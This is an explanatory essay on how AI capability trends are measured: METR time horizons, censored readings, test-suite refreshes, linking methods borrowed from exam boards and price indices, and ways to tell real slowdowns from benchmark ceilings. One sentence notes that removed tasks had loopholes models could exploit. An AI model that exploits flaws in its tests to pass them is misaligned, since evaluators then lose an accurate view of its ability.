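Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the model as having completed some tasks that would take people about 16 hours. Completing a few such tasks is a much lower bar than having a 16-hour time horizon. OpenAI's o3 completed several tasks of more than four hours, according to Kwa and colleagues, although its 50% horizon was only 110 minutes.

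In June, METR gave three time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. Charts usually show one point per model, so anyone adding Sol to a chart has to choose an estimate, and that choice partly determines whether progress seems to have sped up or slowed down.

The 80% horizon was still within the range the suite covers well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours for Mythos Preview and about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. It therefore more than tripled, while the 50% horizon rose from 12 hours to an unspecified figure above 16 hours. Part of the increase in the 80% horizon may come from fewer careless mistakes on easy tasks, since removing those mistakes alone nearly doubled Opus 4.6's 80% horizon. Greater reliability is a real improvement, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model can do proportionally harder work.

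### How a lower bound becomes a plateau

Statisticians call a measurement censored when they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit. A time horizon of "at least 16 hours" is censored, and so is the completion time of a person who gives up on a task after ten hours.

Plotting a censored value as an ordinary point makes progress appear to slow when it hasn't. For example, if four models released four months apart have true horizons of 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours, but the suite can't measure beyond 16 hours, the last two both appear as 16.

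| Months since first model | True horizon | Plotted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 4 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 8 | 24 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 | 48 hours | 16 hours |

The true horizon doubles every four months, but a straight line fitted to the plotted values on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of about 8.6 months. Someone who looked only at the last two points would conclude that progress had stopped.

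Leaving the strongest models off the chart has a similar effect, because the record then stays at the level set by an earlier model. In August 2026, METR's list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. A version of GPT-5.5 had held the ECI record that spring. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it can stand behind. It does not say which reason applies to which model, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

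Leaving a model off the chart misleads readers less than plotting a doubtful estimate, but it still biases the trend if the strongest models are the hardest to measure. An analyst can avoid both problems by keeping those models in the fit and recording each one's time horizon as "more than 16 hours". The fitted trend can then rise above 16 hours for those models. This removes the false plateau, but it doesn't show how fast horizons grew beyond the limit.

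Some analysts use other measures to estimate horizons that METR's suite cannot measure. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. Todd used Anthropic's own capability index, not results on METR's tasks. Such estimates assume that five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon, as they did for models that METR could measure. TH1.1 has no tasks above 30 hours, so nobody can use it to check whether this relationship still holds beyond that length.

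### Whether a few tasks carry the trend

Lee argues that METR could not put a firm upper limit on Opus 4.6's ability because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein made a similar point about the figure: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The long-run trend is much less sensitive to error in a single model's horizon. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in 2019, and seven years later Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. That is roughly 14 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours, the doubling time would be 6.3 months. METR makes this argument in reply to its critics. It stands by its long-run doubling time of 6 to 7 months, but not by the exact horizon of any one model.

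Estimates of recent growth, however, depend heavily on the horizon assigned to Opus 4.6. Lee gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 3 hours on the newer suite, replacing METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older one. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, the frontier horizon doubled every 3 months between the two releases. The doubling time is about 4 months with the single-slope estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes, about 5 months with the private tasks alone, and about 7 months with the estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. These figures assume that GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours in every case, which is roughly right because the changes affect earlier models much less. The test results for these two models are therefore compatible with either a sharp acceleration or none.

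Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than the individual points because all the models attempt the same tasks. A suite that is too easy therefore raises all of their horizons together without changing the growth rate. This reasoning works well in the middle of the suite but fails at the end, where errors affect one model and not its predecessors. For instance, removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but hardly changed most other models' horizons.

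METR concedes much of the criticism. It kept the original suite to about 170 tasks because it preferred quality to quantity. It says this was enough at first but became a problem once measuring models required more tasks of over two hours. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, points out that most of the longer tasks lack measured human completion times. If METR's estimates of those times are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

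Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the people who set the human times are a very small and biased sample. METR agrees that real work is messier and usually requires more background knowledge. In one METR experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as its maintainers did. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The bias would distort the trend only if it differed between short and long tasks, and METR can't rule that out because it has so few human times for the long ones.

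Messiness could also affect the trend if models were improving more slowly on messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 features that make real work harder, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. This is useful evidence against Witkin's broader claim that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the chart, although the models in the study date from before mid-2025 and even its messier tasks were scored automatically.

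METR can't use any of these arguments to measure a model that passes most of its longest tasks. It needed longer tasks, which it added in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published that month, reports results from the extended suite. The suite also includes more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

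## How adding new test items changes the measured rate

METR extended its task suite in November 2026, its second change to the suite that year. Researchers add harder items to a test because they can separate models that all did well on the old ones. But every score and time horizon depends on the items used to measure it, so adding items also changes what is being measured. If the new items differ from the old in anything besides difficulty, part of the apparent speed-up or slowdown comes from the items.

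### A false jump and a false stall

Suppose a developer releases four models, A to D, one every four months, with true horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Researchers test A and B on an old suite, then write longer tasks, guess how long these would take people, and test only C and D on them. If the guesses are double the true times, the horizons of C and D will appear twice as long as they are, and if the guesses are half the true times, they will appear half as long.

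| Model | True horizon | C and D on tasks labelled twice too long | C and D on tasks labelled twice too short | All four on the first set of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| B | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| C | 8 hours | 16 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| D | 16 hours | 32 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |

The true horizon doubles every four months. If the labels are too long, the horizon seems to quadruple between B and C, and the measured doubling time over the whole year is three months. If the labels are too short, progress seems to stop between B and C, and the measured doubling time is six months. Running all four models on the new tasks gives the correct doubling time, even though the horizons are wrong.

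Rerunning only B would be enough here. B's horizon is 4 hours on the old tasks and 8 on the new ones, so the researchers could recover the true series by halving every horizon from the new suite. This works because the new suite overstates every model's horizon by the same factor, though errors in real suites are seldom this uniform.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite, TH1, with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and changed 53 of those it kept. The removed and changed tasks generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit. In 26 cases METR changed its estimate of how long the task takes people, which shifts models' horizons even if they pass and fail the same tasks.

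The new suite measured strong models more precisely. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons, and some changed substantially.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
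| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The new suite shortened the horizons of the weak models and lengthened those of the strong ones, which steepened the trend. Because the horizons moved in opposite directions, no single correction factor could convert one column into the other.

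| Period | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time since 2023 is 21% shorter under TH1.1 than under TH1. METR describes this as progress being 20% more rapid, but the growth rate is 26% higher, because it is inversely proportional to the doubling time. Horizons grew by a factor of 4.6 per year according to TH1 and 6.9 according to TH1.1.

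From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, a span of two years and five months, the time horizon doubled 4.7 times on TH1 and 5.9 times on TH1.1. Half of the difference comes from GPT-4's lower estimate on TH1.1 and half from GPT-5's higher one. Both calculations use the same two models, so the steeper trend is not merely a result of METR re-estimating fewer models.

The drop in GPT-4's estimated horizon probably reflects a small difference in performance. Its horizon lies between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so a few more failures can move the estimate a long way. But GPT-4 alone can't explain the steeper trend, because the doubling time since 2024 also fell, and both GPT-4 versions in the table date from 2023.

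The unchanged figure for the whole period is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. Instead, it combined their TH1 horizons with TH1.1 horizons for later models. The earliest points, which strongly influence the slope of a seven-year line, therefore stayed fixed. The line also fits slightly worse than before, as expected if the recent part has become steeper. If METR had lowered the three old horizons in proportion to GPT-4's, the full series would have shown somewhat faster growth.

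METR notes that its new doubling time since 2023 is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. It adds that this interval measures how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, 102 of them unchanged, so chance should have changed the estimate by less than the interval suggests. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

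Some readers thought the revision showed something new about the models. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 110 days, which is almost exactly the rate the old suite, TH1, gave for the period since 2024. So the acceleration was already visible in TH1, and the new tasks made it look larger.

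### Separating the tasks from the software

When METR changed the tasks, it also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Either change could affect a model's horizon, so METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with both programs to separate the effects.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
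|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

When the software was held fixed, the new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% or 53% and lowered GPT-4o's by 35% or about 17%, depending on which software was used. They barely affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The new tasks therefore widened the range of horizons, as in the full comparison, while the choice of software made little difference on the new suite.

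The software mattered more on the old tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, so their low scores in the second column are partly due to prompts or tools that suited them less well. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the old tasks, its horizon was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, but the difference in its task scores was not statistically significant. Part of any revision to a single model's horizon is therefore noise between runs.

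A change of software can't have caused GPT-4's 35% fall, because METR tested the March 2023 version on the new tasks with Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that TH1.1 could not be the last refresh because the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, and models were improving quickly. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. It solved four of those reliably and had never solved the remaining five.

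The same post predicted that METR's evaluation team might struggle to replace the used-up tasks with new software tasks from a similar distribution that could measure the true horizons of AI agents. It also pointed out that agents had already done very well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler. Longer tasks of that kind might not be hard enough, while tasks that are hard for other reasons would change what the horizon measures.

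The new tasks in the extended suite, TH2, are longer and more open-ended. Some depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results on the tasks that a program can check still followed an exponential trend. Newsroom America gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, and the doubling time reported with the new tasks is about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is shorter than TH1.1's 131 days for the period since 2023 but longer than its 89 days for the period since 2024, so an analyst could present it as a speed-up or a slowdown. Determining which it is requires comparing the two suites over the same period, and preferably with the same models.

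The lengths of the new tasks are another source of uncertainty. TH1 had human completion times for 6 of its 14 long tasks (43%), but TH1.1 had them for only 5 of 31 (16%). Only about half of the attempts in METR's original study succeeded. At that rate, getting one successful time for each of 31 tasks of 100 hours could take about 6,000 hours of work, or three person-years. Analysts therefore have to rely more on estimates as tasks get longer, as in the imaginary example with C and D.

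*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-estimated the horizons on METR's chart while treating human times as uncertain instead of exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

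This is reassuring about errors that affect short and long tasks alike, but ErnestScribbler could not test one error that would affect them differently. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical expert would need. The horizons of the newest models would then be too short, and the trend would understate how fast horizons are growing. The analysis also took METR's choice of tasks as given, and the change in tasks from TH1 to TH1.1 changed the doubling time by 21%.

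### When the new items are a different kind of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that results depend strongly on the kind of task. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed its employees' research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

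Fitting METR's curve through the middle of the two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February. A curve through two points gives only a rough estimate, and the models differ, but the gap is far too large to come from either. If METR replaced its tasks with ones like OpenAI's, every horizon would fall sharply. If it ran only new models on those tasks, the chart would show a sharp drop from the older models to the newer ones.

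The growth rate could change too. These two horizons imply a doubling about every five months, somewhat slower than on METR's suites. With so little data, the difference could be noise, but models may not improve equally fast at tidy exercises and at real research.

The mix of tasks affects the measured success rate even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 46%. If half the tasks were monitoring and the rest were split equally, it would be 54% with the same agents.

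Open-ended tasks also bring back the floor effect. Newsroom America reports that METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. These two verbal grades show improvement but don't give its rate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

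### Corrected problems and new versions of an index

A refresh can change the measured rate even when it is only meant to correct mistakes in the old items. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The record on Tier 4 had been 48% in May. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, almost certainly on the corrected set, because a model that failed the 40% of Tier 4 problems that were faulty could have scored at most 60% on the old one.

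When the old and new sets are plotted as one series, the record rises 40 points in about a month, from 48% to 88%. If no model could pass the faulty problems, 48% on the old set is equivalent to 80% on the new one, and the rise is only 8 points. The Decoder's comparison also suggests a smaller rise, with Fable 5 only 13 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in the spring.

The same adjustment reduces the apparent acceleration on Tier 4, where the record's monthly gain in logits more than tripled after May 2026. Dividing the old scores by 0.6 makes the increase only about one and a half times, from 0.38 logits a month to 0.58. The true increase is probably between these two estimates, because models often pass some faulty items. Running the record-holder from May on the corrected problems would measure it directly.

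Composite indices have the same problem whenever their publishers change the component tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 53 on version 4.3. The model was the same, so the 8-point drop came from the change in the index. A later model that scored 58 on version 4.3 would be 5 points ahead of Astra, but it would appear 3 points behind on a chart that used Astra's older score.

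Old values can also remain where readers don't expect them. Months after the switch to TH1.1, the FAQ on METR's time-horizon page still gave GPT-5's TH1 figure of 2 hours 17 minutes, beside a chart drawn from TH1.1. A reader who compared that figure with Opus 4.6's 12 hours would get a doubling time of about two and a half months instead of three.

### Linking in educational testing

Exam boards face this problem every year. They have to replace questions once candidates have seen them, yet a score of 600 should mean the same ability from one year to the next. Their solution, called linking, depends on something the old and new versions have in common.

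The common element can be a set of questions, called anchor items, that appear in both versions. If this year's candidates do better on the anchors than last year's, they are probably stronger. If they do equally well on the anchors but worse on the other questions, the new questions are probably harder. A common rule of thumb is that anchors should make up at least a fifth of a long test and resemble the whole test in content and difficulty.

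With an S-curve model, the calculation is short. The fit to each version has its own zero and its own unit, so the anchors have one set of difficulties D on the old scale and another on the new. The analyst stretches and shifts the new scale until the anchors have the same average and the same spread on both:

linked capability = A · C + B

A = SD(D_old) / SD(D_new)

B = mean(D_old) − A · mean(D_new)

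SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose the anchors have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9 on the old scale, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the new scale. Then A is 0.9 and B is 0.75, so a capability of 2.0 on the new scale corresponds to 2.55 on the old scale.

METR's TH1 and TH1.1 suites both measure horizons in hours, but an hour is not the same unit of difficulty on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 minutes on TH1.1. The 102 unchanged tasks could serve as anchors to link the two scales.

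Anchors fail if they are too easy or have leaked. A question that both groups answer correctly 98% of the time gives almost no information about the difference between them. If newer models have seen the anchors during training, they will score higher on them than their ability warrants, and the link will overstate progress. Examining boards watch for anchors that suddenly become easier and drop them from the calculation.

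Two versions of a test can also be compared by giving both to the same test-takers. If the same people take both versions, any difference in their scores comes from the tests, apart from the effects of practice and tiredness. This method suits AI models well because a released model's weights don't change when it takes a test. However, developers withdraw old models, which is one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models.

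Linking two test suites through one model can be very noisy. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% with the new suite and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR's estimate of the ratio of new-suite to old-suite horizons would therefore have been about 40% higher if GPT-5 had been the only model on both suites than if Opus 4.5 had been. That difference is about half a doubling, or two months of progress at the recent pace.

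Comparing scores on the same questions over time also requires keeping the test's setting the same. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's survey of pupils' attainment, recorded a sharp fall in reading scores among 9- and 17-year-olds from two years earlier. In the meantime, its staff had rearranged the test booklets, changing the order of the reading questions and placing them next to other subjects. They later gave the old and new arrangements to comparable groups of pupils and found that the change accounted for much of the fall. The equivalent change for AI is a new harness, and METR made a similar comparison by running the same tasks with Vivaria and Inspect.

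### Chained indices and chain drift

Price statisticians also have to replace their items, because shops stop selling old products and start selling new ones. When a new television replaces a different model, they collect the prices of both in an overlapping month. They use the old television for price changes up to that month and the new one for changes after it, then multiply the changes together to get a chained index. This avoids comparing the price of one model with that of the other.

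The same method works for a time horizon. If researchers have tested model B on both suites, they can place a later model C on the old scale:

chained horizon of C = B's old horizon × (C's new horizon / B's new horizon)

If B is GPT-5 and C is Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about three and a half months later, the chained horizon is 138 × 320/214, or 206 minutes. Growth between the two models is 1.5-fold, the same as on TH1.1 alone, and the doubling time is about six months. Joining GPT-5's old horizon directly to Opus 4.5's new one gives 2.3-fold growth and a doubling time of about three months.

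TH1 alone also gives 2.1-fold growth, so the chained figure isn't necessarily the right one. Chaining ensures only that each step compares models on the same tasks. With two models and intervals as wide as METR's, the step remains very uncertain.

Chained indices have a weakness called chain drift, in which the index doesn't return to its starting value even though every price has returned to its original level. Suppose shoppers spend equally on coffee and tea. Coffee halves in price for a month, so the index, weighted by the previous month's spending, falls from 1 to 0.75. Shoppers stock up, and coffee's share of spending rises to 80%. The next month coffee returns to its old price, and the index is multiplied by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1, or 1.8, which brings it to 1.35 although both prices are the same as at the start.

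The index drifts because its weights change in response to the movements it measures. A chain of AI test suites could drift for a similar reason if researchers always linked two suites through the current record-holder. A model usually holds a record partly by luck, so the old suite tends to overestimate its horizon, while the new suite does not have this bias. Each link would then make all later horizons slightly too long. With an error of 10% at each refresh, five refreshes would make horizons 61% too long, which is almost three months of apparent progress at a doubling time of four months.

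Linking through several models, including some that never held the record, reduces this error. Occasionally testing a much older model on the newest suite also helps, because a direct comparison across many refreshes shows how far the chain has drifted. The older model must still pass some of the suite's tasks, which is a reason to keep short tasks after the best models have mastered them.

### What a sound refresh needs

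A sound refresh keeps enough old items to serve as anchors, including some that the best models still fail. It also includes running old models on the new items, with the same harness, before developers withdraw those models. Open-weight models are useful here because researchers can keep running the copies they have saved. Publishing both sets of results where the old and new suites overlap lets others check the link. METR did much of this in January, when it kept 155 tasks, reran 14 models and released its data for both suites.

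METR says it had no fixed rule for choosing tasks. Such a rule would define the population of tasks in advance, for example software jobs of certain kinds and lengths, and draw new items from it at random. Choosing new tasks because current models fail them would lower those models' results and make their successors look better than they are, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. The rule should also cover how human completion times are obtained, because measured times for short tasks and estimated times for long ones are not directly comparable.

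A fixed rule conflicts with the purpose of a refresh if the population contains too few hard tasks. METR then has to define a new population, as it did by adding open-ended work, and should chart the result as a separate series. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when benchmarks grow to include longer tasks. These plots can show whether success falls with task length among the new items as it did among the old. If it doesn't, a horizon from the longer suite does not continue the earlier series, even if the points line up smoothly.

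## How to tell a real slowdown from a measurement ceiling

Refreshing a test can take months, and in the meantime analysts have to decide what a flattening line means. The usual case for not taking it at face value has three premises:

1. The measured rate of progress fell.
2. The tests behind it were near their limits when it fell.
3. Near a test's limit, scores rise slowly even if capability rises as fast as before.

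The fall is therefore weak evidence that the models are improving more slowly. The third premise holds for any S-shaped curve, so disputes about particular cases are mostly about the second. That premise is easy to abuse, because someone who expects progress to continue can always assume that faulty items put the ceiling just above the latest score. The leading scores on LiveBench, for example, are around 79%, and blaming the ceiling there is a guess until somebody finds the faulty items.

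### Why "so progress continued" does not follow

All three premises would also be true if the models had reached 98% on every test and then stopped improving. The argument therefore removes a reason to believe in a slowdown, but it is not evidence that the models kept improving.

If the best score on a test of 500 valid items is 98.2%, it should reach about 99.3% next quarter if it keeps gaining one logit per quarter, and about 98.9% if that pace has halved. A score of 98.9% is a little less than twice as likely if the pace has halved as if it hasn't. An analyst who had put the chance of a halving at 30% should therefore raise it to about 43%.

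From a starting score of 50%, an unchanged pace would give 73.1% and a halved pace 62.2%. If luck on individual items were the only source of error, a result of 62.2% would favour the halved pace by more than a million to one.

So a small gain near the ceiling should still move the analyst's estimate slightly towards a slowdown. It never favours continued progress.

### Two worlds, one set of scores

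In World A, the frontier gains one logit a quarter, and 5% of the test's items are so faulty that no model passes them. In World B, the frontier gains only half a logit a quarter, and 2% of the items are faulty. Both start at a logit of 2 on the sound items. Multiplying the S-curve by the share of sound items gives these scores:

| Quarter | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 86.3% |
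| 2 | 90.5% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 93.4% |

Models improved twice as fast in World A, but on a 500-item test each of the last two scores differs between the two worlds by less than one item. Only the first score differs noticeably, by 2.6 points, and on a test of that length chance typically moves a score in the mid-80s by about 1.6 points. An analyst who somehow knew that one of these two worlds was the real one could use the three scores to pick the right one about four times in five.

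In practice, the analyst doesn't know the starting point either. In a World C with no faulty items, a frontier that started at 84.2% and gained half a logit a quarter would score 89.8% and 93.6% in the next two quarters. Those scores are within 0.7 points of World A's in every quarter, so an analyst couldn't tell the two worlds apart with 500 items.

Waiting helps tell the two worlds apart, but slowly. World A's scores can never exceed 95%, while World B's would reach 97.3% after another year, so World B would by then have the higher score despite its slower progress.

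### Auditing the remaining failures

The quickest way to tell the two worlds apart is to read the questions the best model still gets wrong. In the third quarter, it fails about 33 of the 500 questions in either world. About 25 of those questions are faulty in World A, compared with about 10 in World B. Reviewing 33 questions is a smaller job than OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

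Reviewers must tell faulty items from merely hard ones, which is difficult when a question is at the edge of what experts know. The calculation also assumes that models never pass a faulty item, but both SWE-bench audits found that they sometimes do.

Even a good audit gives only a rough estimate of how fast models are improving. If reviewers put World A's ceiling at 96% instead of 95%, the last quarter's gain comes out as 0.74 logits instead of 1, and if they put it at 94%, the gain is 1.63. Misjudging five items is enough to cause either error. An audit can therefore establish that a ceiling is close without showing how fast the models are improving beneath it.

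### Items in the middle of the range

An analyst who has results for each item can drop the items that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails, then track the scores of frontier models on the rest. The analyst doesn't have to judge which items are faulty, because an item that no model passes is dropped whatever the reason.

The analyst has to choose the items using models that are not part of the comparison. Keeping only the items that last year's model failed would make this year's model look better through regression to the mean, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. The method also assumes that the remaining items test the same skills as the ones removed. If the remaining items are mostly chemistry questions, the results will mostly reflect progress in chemistry.

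A smaller test is also noisier. If only 60 of the 500 items are left, chance typically moves a score of 50% by about 6.5 percentage points. Results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, which is why Ho and colleagues built their index from overall scores.

### A harder test for old and new models

Suppose researchers run all three models from each world on a sound test that is three logits harder. The models would score 27%, 50% and 73% in World A, and 27%, 38% and 50% in World B. On 500 items, the 23-point gap in the third quarter is about ten times the error expected from chance.

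This works only if researchers also run the old models on the new test, with the same harness. The new test must also not be so hard that scores near zero hide the difference. On a 50-problem test eight logits harder than the original, the best model would solve fewer than one problem on average, whether or not progress had really slowed.

The harder test also has to measure the same ability as the old one. A harder mathematics test may require long proofs where the old one required calculation, and developers may have started training models on proofs in the meantime. The result would then reflect ability at proofs, but it wouldn't show whether scores on the old test flattened because of a ceiling.

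### Top readings as lower bounds

Fitting a trend to censored readings, such as "more than 16 hours", takes one change to the usual calculation. An ordinary reading pulls the trend towards itself. For a reading above a limit L, the fit instead uses the probability that the true value exceeds L, given the trend:

P = Φ((ŷ − ln L)/d)

Here ŷ is the trend's prediction for the logarithm of the time horizon, d is the typical error of a reading on that scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance into a probability. The further the prediction is above the limit, the closer P is to 1.

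Suppose four models released four months apart have measured time horizons of 6 hours, 12 hours, "more than 16" and "more than 16". Suppose also that the measurement error d is 0.5, or about a factor of 1.65. If horizons double every four months, the last two models should have horizons of 24 and 48 hours, and there is a 78% chance that both measure above 16 hours. If horizons had stopped growing at 12 hours, that chance would be only 8%, so the data are fairly strong evidence against a plateau at 12 hours.

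If horizons had instead stopped at 20 hours, the probability would be 45%. The evidence hardly distinguishes that stall from continued doubling. A straight-line fit will still extend past 48 hours because it assumes that the trend below the limit continues above it, so it can't be used to detect a real plateau that begins just beyond the limit.

### Measures with different limits

One of the better ways to tell a general slowdown from a ceiling is to compare several measures that reach their ceilings at different points, which requires no new testing. A general slowdown should appear on every measure at about the same date, while a ceiling should appear at about the same score, whatever the date.

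The ECI record was nearly flat from April to July 2026, but the record on ARC-AGI-3, which was far from its ceiling, kept rising by about one logit a month. The FrontierMath Tier 4 record also rose, although corrections to the problems account for much of that. These results made a general halt in AI progress unlikely well before GPT-6 Astra's release in September ended the pause in the ECI record.

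This comparison assumes that the same improvements raise scores on all the measures. Those with scores that can still rise tend to be new, and developers may concentrate on them for that reason, so their scores could rise while progress slows on everything else. The measures also overlap, since Epoch AI's index includes FrontierMath.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tests whether four measures have followed a single straight line since 2023. Three of them show strong evidence of faster progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. Of the curves Epoch AI compared, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, best predicted data left out of the fit. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

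Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate. Three measures agree, so the acceleration is less likely to come from a quirk of one test, though all three cover largely the same models.

### Looking for a break in the trend

Analysts can also ask whether the trend changed at some date without deciding beforehand what that date was. Ho and colleagues did this by fitting two straight lines to the frontier's capability, C. If the lines meet at the break, the equations are

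C(t) = a + b₁(t − τ) before date τ

C(t) = a + b₂(t − τ) after date τ

The fit estimates the date τ as well as the two slopes. If b₂/b₁ exceeds a chosen threshold, it reports an acceleration.

The method was tested on simulated data. In each simulation, the models' capability rose at a steady rate until a certain date and faster after it, while the difficulty of the benchmarks rose steadily throughout. Capability and difficulty were converted into benchmark scores, and the method estimated capability from the scores alone, to check whether the fit could find the date when growth sped up.

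With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise rose from half its baseline level to four times that level. It was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter did. Detection time varied surprisingly little whether the pace doubled, quadrupled or rose eightfold.

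In simulations with no change of pace, the method also falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of runs on average, and in between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. One likely reason is that the fit picks the date at which the two lines differ most, so a few lucky releases near the end can look like a break. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues call the method "ad hoc" and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

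On real data, the fit placed a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast and just short of the threshold of 2. Given the rate of false alarms, this would be weak evidence on its own. Kwa and colleagues' time horizons provide some support, since their doubling time appears to have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, an acceleration of 1.75 times. The two estimates come from different kinds of test but cover many of the same models. Both also compare the later pace with a period that included a long flat stretch after GPT-4, which lowers the earlier slope and raises the ratio.

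Ho and colleagues simulated only accelerations, so their results don't show whether the method could detect a slowdown. A slowdown would probably be harder to detect. At the usual 14 ECI points a year, a doubled pace puts the frontier 3.5 points above its old trend after three months, while a halved pace puts it only 1.75 points below. The 90% interval for a single recent model can be more than 6 points wide. Records also arrive in steps, so the months before a big release can look like a slowdown, as they did on the ECI in mid-2026.

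In the simulations, benchmark difficulty also rose on schedule, however the models performed. Real test-makers sometimes fall behind, and the ceiling then bends the trend line downwards, which would cause false alarms in a search for slowdowns. The 38% rate from the simulations therefore probably understates how often such a search would go wrong.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

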